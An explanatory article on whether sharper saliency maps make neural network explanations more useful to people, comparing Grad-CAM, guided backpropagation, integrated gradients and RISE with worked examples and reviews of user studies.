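# Do sharper saliency maps make neural network explanations more useful to people?

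## What a saliency map shows, and what "sharper" and "useful" mean

A saliency map is a grid of scores, the same size as the image, that estimates how much each location mattered to a neural network's output. Software usually displays it as a heatmap, with warm colours for high scores. Researchers compute these maps because a modern network has too many learned numbers for anyone to work out the reasons for a decision by reading them. In vision research, "saliency model" has a different meaning: a model that predicts which parts of a picture people will look at. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) applies measures from that field to explanations of networks.

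The network is usually an image classifier. It takes the pixel values of a photograph and outputs a number, the class score, for each class, such as "dog" or "cat". It predicts the class with the highest score. The network is made of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole network as a chain of these steps. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images, each layer outputs a stack of grids called feature maps, and each map shows where in the picture one learned pattern appears. Feature maps from late layers are coarse. If a network reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a 7 by 7 grid, each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

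There is no single correct way to turn all this into one score per location. As Wang and colleagues point out, a map has as many unknown scores as the image has pixels and only one prediction to account for, so infinitely many maps would do, and "importance" has no settled mathematical definition. Three families of methods have grown up around different choices:

- A class activation map is a weighted sum of the feature maps of a late layer (Grad-CAM is the best-known variety).
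- A masking method hides parts of the image, records how the output changes, and scores locations from those changes (RISE does this with random masks).
- A backpropagation-based map comes from passing a signal from the class score back through the layers to the individual pixels (guided backpropagation is one example).

A saliency map from any family of methods can show where in an image the evidence was, but not how the network interpreted it. If the map highlights a dog's head, the network could be responding to ears, fur or a collar. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, treats this limit as central to whether such maps help anyone.

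### Four meanings of "sharper"

"Sharper" can refer to at least four properties of a saliency map. Backpropagation-based maps tend to show fine lines, while class activation maps tend to show blurred patches, so it is natural to call the backpropagation-based maps sharper.

Resolution is the size of the smallest region that a method can score separately, before the map is enlarged for display. Smoothly stretching a 7-by-7 grid over a photograph adds no information. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, varied resolution while keeping the model and the basic method the same. Their method divides the class score into shares and passes them back through the network, layer by layer. From a chosen layer on, they could ignore the network's weights and spread each share evenly over the pixels beneath, which gives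 a coarser map. They concluded from inspecting the results that fine maps show the local cues a classifier responds to, such as hard edges, while coarse maps show its general focus of attention. They did not test this on users, but it suggests that fine and coarse maps may be suited to different questions.

A map is sparser when more of its total score is concentrated in a few pixels. It has edge detail when it traces lines and contours in the picture. Fit is how closely the high scores fill the object's outline and stay inside it.

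Of the four, sparsity has the most standard measure, the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, checked fifteen measures against six properties they thought a measure of sparsity should have, and only the Gini index had them all. To compute it, take the absolute values of the $N$ scores and sort them from the smallest, $c_{(1)}$, to the largest, $c_{(N)}$. Then, with $\lVert c\rVert_1$ for their sum,

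$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\lVert c\rVert_1}\left(\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}\right).$$

For a map of four pixels with scores 0, 0, 0 and 1, only the last term is nonzero. It equals 1 × 0.5/4 = 0.125, so G = 1 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.75. For an even map with scores 1, 1, 1 and 1, each pixel holds a quarter of the total and the four bracketed weights (0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125) add up to 2, so G = 1 − 2 × 0.25 × 2 = 0. The highest possible value is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.75 for four pixels. For a full-sized photograph, this maximum is so close to 1 that *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) gives 1 as the value for a single lit pixel.

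Some of the properties that make the Gini index attractive in general make it a poor guide to how a map looks. It ignores position, so shuffling all the pixels leaves it unchanged. It also stays the same if every score is copied the same number of times, so enlarging a coarse grid by repeating its cells does not affect it. Squaring the scores of a map with values 1, 2, 3 and 4 raises the index from 0.25 to about 0.42, although this neither changes the ranking of the pixels nor adds information about the network. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) notes more generally that a map can look more or less focused with no change in the ranking.

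An 8 by 8 pixel toy picture shows how a map can have some of the four properties without the others. The picture has a square object, four pixels wide, in the middle and a thin frame around the border. Here are four possible maps for it.

| Map | Smallest region scored | Gini index | Traces lines? | Share of score inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint speckle, nearly even everywhere | 1 pixel | near 0 | no | about 25% |
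| Top-left quarter lit, the rest zero | 4 × 4 pixels | 0.75 | no | 25% |
| Frame and edge of the object lit | 1 pixel | 0.375 | yes | 30% |
| Object filled in evenly | 2 × 2 pixels | 0.75 | no | 100% |

The speckle has the finest possible resolution but no other merit. The lit quarter has the same Gini index as the filled-in object, though it misses three-quarters of the object. The properties are partly related, since a method that scores four-by-four blocks of pixels cannot trace a one-pixel line. But a high value on one is only weak evidence of high values on the others. If the object filled the whole picture, for example, the best-fitting map would be even and have a Gini index of zero.

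Sparsity depends on the network as well as the method. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018), Chalasani, Chen and colleagues applied the same method to two networks that both correctly labelled a picture "bird". One network had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, in which each training image is altered slightly in a way chosen to make the network fail. The adversarially trained network's map was much sparser.

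Chalasani and colleagues call sparse maps human-friendly, and *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) likewise assumes that sparser maps are easier to understand. This is a reasonable guess about people, since a sparse map gives them fewer places to look. But in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim give sparsity as an example of a proxy that is legitimate only if human experiments have already justified it. A map can also be sparse because it wrongly hides key features. In *GANMEX* (2020), the researchers suspected that this was part of the reason one popular method scored well for sparsity on the Gini index.

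### Plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Usefulness is a third property, the measured improvement in a person's performance on a task when they can see the map.

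How closely a map fits the object's outline is a matter of plausibility. To score it, researchers usually have a person draw a region around the object, then count how many of the important pixels fall inside (*EvalAttAI*, 2023). But the network may not be using the object. Wang and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map for that classifier would highlight the snow and not the animal. It would score badly on fit and look wrong to most viewers, but it would show a developer what they needed to see. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) claims that the implausible explanations are the really useful ones. That fits the wolf example but seems too strong as a rule, since a map can also be implausible because it is wrong about the network.

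Networks can also be trained to produce more plausible maps. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually appeared with one class of garment. They then trained networks with an extra penalty whenever the saliency map disagreed with the garment's outline. Agreement between the maps and the outlines rose by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on test images where the shortcut no longer predicted the class rose by at most 1.6 points, compared with up to 4.8 points for methods that altered the training images, for instance by removing the background. After training with the penalty, the maps looked much more as if the networks relied on the clothing, but the networks' behaviour had changed rather little.

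Faithfulness is harder to establish than fit, since nobody knows which parts of an image the network really used. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring it, because people who understood the model well enough to mark an explanation right or wrong would not need the explanation. Researchers instead erase the pixels a map ranks highest and check whether the class score falls, or build artificial data in which they know the relevant region in advance. Neither approach measures how sharp the map is. *A matter of attitude* (2023) proposes techniques that give less noise and better-defined shapes, but concedes that this does not prove them better, because a noisier map could be more faithful.

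A saliency map can be useful without being faithful, so better performance by users doesn't prove that a map is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its decisions about a text by highlighting parts of it. The system highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its decision, but a user who trusts the sensible-looking explanations and doubts the silly ones will do better with them than without.

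### Measuring usefulness

Most experiments on usefulness give people one of three kinds of task and compare those who see a map with those who see no map or a different one.

In forward simulation, a person sees an input with its explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If a classifier takes a husky for a wolf, the right answer is "wolf". In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 participants line charts with highlighted stretches and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. Participants did 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without it. Faithfulness, measured as the highlight's overlap with the stretch that determined the AI's answer, was 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the group. Predictions were less accurate at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100, but no worse at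 55 than at 70, and the comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did well. The researchers used charts so that participants could not rely on visual intuition, as people can with photographs of dogs.

In another kind of task, the person looks for model errors. They see the image, the prediction and the map, and judge whether the prediction is correct, or whether the model relied on something irrelevant like the snow. In the remaining kind, the person classifies the image, for example by identifying a bird species or deciding whether a scan contains a tumour, and has the model's prediction and map as advice. Müller, who reviewed 68 user studies, calls this last kind image-focused and the others AI-focused. Someone doing an image-focused task can ignore the map and look at the picture.

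Many studies also ask participants how much they trust the system or how satisfied they are with the explanation. These ratings are easy to collect, and they matter if people might refuse to use the system at all. They do not measure usefulness, because more trust is an improvement only if it goes to the right predictions. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images and gets 80 right. Without maps, a user accepts 70 of the correct labels and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, and so judges 80 labels correctly. With attractive maps, the same user accepts 76 correct labels but rejects only 2 wrong ones. The user now accepts 94 labels instead of 80, but judges only 78 correctly.

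Participants in *HIVE* (2021) tended to believe that predictions were correct when they came with explanations. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), people were very confident in wrong readings of saliency maps about as often as in right ones. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, participants' own ratings tracked their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, which users of a real system cannot check.

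The clearest case involves a different type of explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage, with advice from a simulated AI. For half the session the AI justified its advice with four photographs of similar plates, and for the other half with a list of the ingredients it had recognised. The 65 people who saw both trusted the ingredient lists more, and 63 per cent preferred them. But when the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 48 per cent of the time with the lists and 63 per cent of the time with the photographs.

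Buçinca and colleagues also ran a forward simulation version with the same two types of explanation and 183 other participants. This time people preferred the photographs, but they predicted the AI's decisions with 64 per cent accuracy using either type. The researchers suggest that forward simulation forces people to study the explanation, while someone making their own decision may hardly glance at it. If so, a map that helps people predict a classifier's decisions may still do little to help a doctor read a scan.

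## Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation: a blurred map and a detailed one

Grad-CAM marks a photograph with a few soft patches, while guided backpropagation covers it with fine lines. Comparing how well people do with each would not isolate the effect of detail, because the two methods also trace the class score back to the image differently.

### From class activation maps to Grad-CAM

The original class activation map, or CAM, depends on a particular network design. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used classifiers that end in two simple steps. The network averages each of its last feature maps over all locations, which leaves one number per map. It then computes each class score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells in a map,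 and $w^c_k$ for the learned weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. The score for class $c$ is

$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The right-hand side adds the same terms in a different order, which splits the score by location. The sum in brackets is the class activation map, and its average over all the cells is the class score.

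This rearrangement is impossible for the many networks that have further layers between the last feature maps and the class scores. Zhou and colleagues had to remove such layers from VGG, a widely used network, and retrain it. Its error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent.

Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by taking the weights from gradients. The gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the class score changes when the value of one cell rises slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies the gradients for training networks, computes all these rates in a single backward pass. Grad-CAM averages them over each feature map, uses the averages as weights, and keeps only the positive part of the weighted sum:

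$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a network like the one Zhou and colleagues used, the gradient is $w^c_k/Z$ in every cell, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM apart from a constant factor and the removal of negative values. In other networks the gradient varies from cell to cell, and averaging discards that variation. Selvaraju and colleagues accepted this loss because averaging handled noisy gradients and located objects better than taking the maximum did.

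Here is an example with two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells and made-up gradients for the class "dog":

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\\0.2&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}-1.5&-0.5\\-1.2&-0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradients average 0.5 for $A^1$ and −1 for $A^2$. The weighted sum and its positive part are therefore

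$$0.5A^1 - A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing by the largest value gives 1 and 0.5 in the top row, and software then stretches the grid smoothly over the photograph. If the weights for "cat" are −0.5 and 1, the same feature maps give a map with zeros in the top row and 1 and 2 in the bottom row. Changing the class changes the weights, which can move the highlight to a different part of the picture.

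Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because the cells with those values probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without this step, their maps sometimes also highlighted those objects. But discarding negative values also hides evidence against the class from the user.

### Where the blur comes from

A standard ResNet-50, another common classifier, reduces a 224-pixel image to a final grid of 7 by 7 cells, so Grad-CAM gives a single score to each 32-pixel square. A bird's eye and beak can easily fall within the same square. The value of each final cell also depends on a region of the photograph much larger than its own square, because convolutions mix neighbouring cells.

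Grad-CAM also works on any of the earlier layers, which have finer grids. But Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps got progressively worse at earlier layers, whose units respond to simpler patterns in smaller parts of the image. The last convolutional layer is a compromise between information about what is in the image and information about where it is.

Making the last layer itself finer does seem to help. Zhou and colleagues cut several layers from GoogLeNet, which raised its final grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14, and used the maps to draw boxes around objects. The share of images with a wrong label or a badly placed box fell from 60.1 to 56.4 per cent, even though the share with a wrong label rose from 31.9 to 35.0 per cent. They credit the finer grid, but they had also added a new layer and retrained the network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the grid's effect. A well-placed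 box also shows only that the map fits the object, not that it helps a user.

The blur hardly matters for some purposes. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It scored 82 per cent on a test set balanced by gender. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair, and the researchers found that 78 per cent of the pictures of doctors showed men and 93 per cent of the pictures of nurses showed women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images the same, test accuracy rose to 90 per cent. The researchers only had to see whether the maps highlighted a face or a white coat or stethoscope, and VGG-16's 14 by 14 grid was fine enough for that. Still, this is a demonstration by the method's inventors, with no comparison group. Counting the men and women in the training pictures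 would have exposed the same problem.

### Gradients at the level of single pixels

Backpropagation can also continue past the feature maps, down to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began from the case of a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The size of a pixel's weight then shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

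$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, and $w$ holds one gradient for each colour channel of each pixel, or 150,528 numbers for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each gradient and gave each pixel the largest of its three values.

This is the finest resolution a saliency map can have, but the result usually looks like scattered dots, somewhat denser around the object. One reason is that a pixel's gradient adds up positive and negative contributions from an enormous number of paths through the network. Neighbouring pixels meet slightly different weights, so their totals can differ a lot after the contributions cancel. The gradient can also jump when a tiny change to the image switches some ReLU units on or off, which is why a method called SmoothGrad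 averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Wang and colleagues describe another hypothesis, from Kim and colleagues, that the noise comes from irrelevant features that happen to be active and so let the backward signal through. Kim and colleagues' remedy, RectGrad, blocks the signal at a unit unless the unit's activation multiplied by the signal exceeds a threshold.

These explanations are compatible, and none implies that the dots are a mistake. If a network's score is that sensitive to individual pixels, a tidier map would be less faithful to the network's local behaviour.

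A more serious limitation is that the gradient describes the effect of very small changes. Consider a network with a single pixel whose score is twice the brightness until it reaches 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At full brightness the gradient is zero, although the score would be zero without the pixel. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the 2017 paper that introduced integrated gradients, deals with this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, to the actual image $x$. The score of pixel $i$ is

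$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da.$$

In the one-pixel example, the gradient is 2 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half. The average gradient is 1, and the pixel's score is also 1. In practice, software averages the gradient at points along the path. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 points are enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral, but the choice of baseline is an open question.

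*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that, for a differentiable network, integrated gradients scores add up exactly to the difference between the outputs for the image and for the baseline. It also repeats a claim that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points to counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Within a restricted class of methods, it proves that integrated gradients is the only one that satisfies each of four other sets of assumptions.

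Some of the visible detail in the map comes from the photograph's own contrast rather than from the network, because each pixel's average gradient is multiplied by $x_i - x'_i$. A black pixel therefore always scores zero against a black baseline, however much the classifier depends on it, and a bright pixel gets a larger score than a dim one with the same average gradient.

### How guided backpropagation gets clean lines

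Guided backpropagation changes how the signal passes backward through ReLU units. In the plain gradient, a unit passes the signal on if its input was positive when the network processed the image, and blocks it otherwise. An older method called deconvolution ignores the unit's input and blocks the signal if it is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) as a variant of deconvolution that suits a wider range of networks. It applies both tests, so a unit blocks the signal if either the unit's input or the signal is negative (*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2016).

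| Unit's input | Signal from above | Plain gradient passes | Deconvolution passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As a result, a pixel shows up in the map only if some path connects it to the class score entirely through active units and links with a positive effect. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) gives this as the reason guided backpropagation maps contain many more zeros than plain gradients. The rule removes so much that the map would be cleaner and sparser even if the network had learned nothing sensible. The numbers in the map are also no longer gradients, so they don't measure how much the score would change if a pixel did. Wang and colleagues also point out that the method cannot show negative influences on the output.

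The lines come from the network's first layer, which in an image classifier typically contains many small filters that respond to edges and changes of colour. When the backward signal reaches this layer, it adds a copy of each active filter at the place where that filter responded. Guided backpropagation removes negative signals, so these copies cancel out less, and together they trace the contours of the photograph. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue from a mathematical analysis that guided backpropagation and deconvolution essentially recover part of the input image, a process unrelated to the network's decision. This fits with later tests in which guided backpropagation maps changed little after researchers replaced learned weights with random ones.

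A small calculation shows how the class gets lost. Suppose a network has two units near the top, left and right. The score for "dog" is left minus right, and the score for "truck" is right minus left. Each layer below also has a left and a right unit, and each unit feeds the unit above it on the same side with weight 2 and the one on the other side with weight 1. All the units are active. For "dog", the plain gradient starts as (1, −1). One layer down, the left unit receives 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 and the right unit receives 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, so the gradient is (1, −1) again, as it is in every layer below. For "truck", it is (−1, 1) in every layer.

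Guided backpropagation sets the −1 to zero at the start. The signal for "dog" is then (1, 0), and in the layers below it becomes (2, 1), (5, 4) and (14, 13). For "truck" it becomes (1, 2), (4, 5) and (13, 14). After three layers the two maps are almost the same, with both sides lit about equally. Real networks also have negative weights and inactive units, so they don't behave this neatly, but the example shows that blocking negative signals can remove the differences between classes.

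### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted an explanation to pick out the object that belongs to the class and to show fine detail. Grad-CAM did the first and guided backpropagation the second, so they combined them in Guided Grad-CAM. It enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiplies each pixel's value by the same pixel's value in the guided backpropagation map. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" is close to zero over the dog, so the dog's outline disappears and the cat's remains.

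Selvaraju and colleagues say that the combined map reveals features that matter for the class, such as the cat's stripes. But stripes are also strong edges, which guided backpropagation tends to highlight whether or not the decision depended on them. Suppose the network recognised the cat mainly by its ears, and the coarse patch covered the ears and part of the striped back. The combined map could easily show the stripes sharply, and a viewer would probably take this as stronger evidence that the network had used them than the blurred patch alone.

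### What the human studies tested

The Grad-CAM paper reports two early experiments with people, both on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers produced the maps from two networks, AlexNet and the deeper VGG-16, which they had adapted to PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with labelled objects.

In one experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object, such as a horse and a person, and made maps for one of the two. Workers saw each map without the photograph and said which object it depicted. The 43 workers rated four types of map for 90 combinations of image and class. Each map received nine ratings, so each type received 810.

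Workers named the right class 44.44 per cent of the time with guided backpropagation and 61.23 per cent with Guided Grad-CAM. Multiplying deconvolution maps by Grad-CAM in the same way raised accuracy from 53.33 to 60.37 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so even the best maps were only 11 points better than chance. It isn't clear why guided backpropagation came out below 50. Ratings by the same worker or of the same picture are not independent, so the 810 ratings carry less information than 810 independent ones would. Workers did worse with guided backpropagation than with deconvolution, although Selvaraju and colleagues remark that guided backpropagation looks nicer.

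In the other experiment, 54 workers compared two "robots", which were AlexNet and VGG-16. VGG-16 is the better classifier, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against AlexNet's 69.20 (this measures how well a network ranks pictures that contain an object above pictures that don't). The researchers used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so workers could judge the networks only by their maps. Workers rated one robot against the other on a five-point scale, from clearly less reasonable (−2) to clearly more reasonable (+2), and the networks swapped places at random. VGG-16 averaged +1.00 with guided backpropagation and +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

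At first sight this looks like good news for detailed maps. But the researchers never showed anyone the coarse Grad-CAM map by itself:

| | Without the coarse map | With the coarse map |
|---|---|---|
| Without pixel detail | not tested | Grad-CAM alone: not tested |
| With pixel detail | Guided backpropagation: 44.44%, +1.00 | Guided Grad-CAM: 61.23%, +1.27 |

Both tested maps have pixel-level detail, but only one includes the coarse map, so the results show that adding coarse information about location to a detailed map helped. Testing whether adding detail to a coarse map helps would require comparing the entries in the right-hand column. The naming task couldn't be used for this, because a soft patch without the photograph doesn't look like a horse or a person. The workers needed outlines to recognise anything, whereas most users of a saliency map can also see the picture.

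The coarse map also makes the detailed one sparser, so workers who saw Guided Grad-CAM had fewer lines to sort through as well as better information about the class. Either could have helped them. In the robot comparison, a control map that erased the same amount of detail in random places would have separated these effects.

The reliability scores are also limited because the experiment used only one pair of networks. AlexNet's first layer has large filters that move across the image four pixels at a time, while VGG-16 uses small filters that move one pixel at a time. Since guided backpropagation builds its maps from these filters, VGG-16's maps may look finer and neater for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Workers may have found the robot with the neater maps more reasonable. That would explain why VGG-16 still scored a full point with guided backpropagation, even though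 those maps contain so little information about the class. A fairer test would include a badly trained VGG-16 and a well-trained AlexNet, so that neat maps did not always come from the better classifier.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared the faithfulness of all three maps. They covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how far the class score fell, and correlated these drops with each type of map. The rank correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. Adding pixel detail to Grad-CAM therefore raised the correlation by only 0.007. All three correlations are weak, and covering whole patches can't reveal much about the value of finer detail. Even so, the combined map's advantage over guided backpropagation seems to come almost entirely from Grad-CAM. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) later compared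 Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation directly in an experiment with 166 people and found that Grad-CAM improved users' abilities more.

### Use on vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which work differently from older networks such as AlexNet and VGG-16. A typical vision transformer cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each square by a list of numbers. Each layer updates every list using information from all the others. To apply Grad-CAM, software arranges the lists from a late layer into a 14 by 14 grid and treats the numbers at the same position in each list as one feature map.

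Many vision transformers compute the class score from an extra list that doesn't belong to any square. The squares' own lists in the final layer's output then have no effect on the score, so their gradients are zero and the user has to pick an earlier point in the network. Each list can also draw on the whole picture from the first layer onwards, so a high score at one square is weaker evidence about that part of the photograph than it would be in a convolutional network.

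Plain gradients and integrated gradients need only a network with gradients, so they work unchanged on vision transformers. Guided backpropagation cannot be applied unchanged to most vision transformers because they use GELU instead of ReLU, and GELU is a smooth function with no clear on and off states. Software that changes the backward rule only at ReLU units would return the plain gradient for such a network.

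## RISE: maps built from random masks

RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) needs only a model's inputs and outputs, not its gradients or feature maps, so it works unchanged on a vision transformer or on a commercial model that users can reach only through a web service. It runs the classifier on thousands of copies of a photograph, each with different parts hidden. A location gets a high score if the class score tends to be high when that location is visible.

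In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a ResNet-50 network detected a cow in a picture of several sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, which a map can do without being sharp. They suggest that the training photographs contained few black sheep.

### From random masks to a map

With the paper's settings and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the procedure is:

1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid and set each cell to 1 (keep) or 0 (hide) with equal probability.
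2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels. Each cell now covers about 32 by 32 pixels, and the values shade gradually between neighbouring cells.
3. Cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random position, which shifts the cells by up to 32 pixels in each direction.
4. Multiply the photograph by this mask, so that pixels with a mask value of 0 disappear and pixels with a value between 0 and 1 become dimmer.
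5. Run the classifier on the result and record the class score, here a probability between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat with thousands of masks, then average the masks, giving each one a weight equal to its class score.

Write $I$ for the image, $M_i$ for mask number $i$, $N$ for the number of masks, $f$ for the class score and $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The score of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda).$$

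The expected mask value, $\mathbb{E}[M]$, is 0.5 here. If the masks contained only zeros and ones, $S(\lambda)$ would estimate the average class score over the masked images in which pixel $\lambda$ is visible.

As an example, take a picture of four pixels and a classifier that gives "dog" a score of 0.8 whenever the top-left pixel is visible and 0 otherwise. Leave out the enlarging and shifting, and suppose the random draw produces these four masks:

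$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad M_3=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M_4=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The class scores are 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0, and $N\,\mathbb{E}[M]$ is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The map is therefore

$$\frac{0.8M_1+0.8M_2}{2}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.4&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top-left pixel correctly gets the highest score. The other three pixels have no effect on the classifier, so their scores should be equal. But the bottom-right pixel gets 0 because neither of the masks that kept it also kept the top-left pixel. Using all 16 possible masks would give 0.8 for the top-left pixel and 0.4 for each of the others.

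Even in that exact map, irrelevant pixels score 0.4, because the top-left pixel is visible in half of the images that show those pixels. The map's Gini index is only 0.15. If software rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 for display, the irrelevant pixels drop to 0 and the index rises to 0.75. Sparsity figures for RISE maps therefore mean little unless the scaling is also reported.

### What sets the sharpness

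RISE gives every pixel its own score, but *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that the size of the masks' cells limits the effective resolution. Nearby pixels have nearly the same value in every mask, so they get nearly the same score. The random shifts keep the grid from showing in the map but don't make the map much finer. With 32-pixel cells, RISE has about the same resolution as Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50.

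Petsiuk and colleagues had two reasons for not hiding pixels individually. Changing scattered single pixels can change a network's output sharply for reasons that have little to do with the picture's content. There are also $2^{50{,}176}$ ways to keep or hide the pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph, compared with $2^{49}$ for a 7 by 7 grid, and a larger set of possible masks requires a larger sample. The smooth enlargement blurs the map further, but it also keeps the masks from adding sharp edges to the picture.

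A finer grid therefore needs more masks, and each mask requires another run of the model. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many masks. If halving the width of the cells cuts each cell's effect on the class score to a quarter, and the noise per pixel stays the same for a given number of masks, it takes sixteen times as many masks to see the smaller effects as clearly, or 128,000 instead of 8,000. The true increase may be smaller, because the class score tends to vary less from mask to mask when the cells are small.

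Some of the noise arises because the formula divides by the expected number of masks that keep a pixel visible rather than the actual number. If a classifier gave 0.9 to every masked copy of a picture, the map should be flat. But with 8,000 masks and an expected count of 4,000, a pixel visible 4,050 times would score 0.911, while one visible 3,950 times would score 0.889. Stretched over the full range of colours, such differences might look like a real pattern.

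### Maps that differ from run to run

In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) tested how many masks RISE needs to give the same map every time. They used ResNet-50 to make three maps of each picture, each from a separate set of 32,768 masks, and measured the distances between the maps. With the standard grid and masks that kept half the image, the maps agreed closely enough for only 389 of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs.

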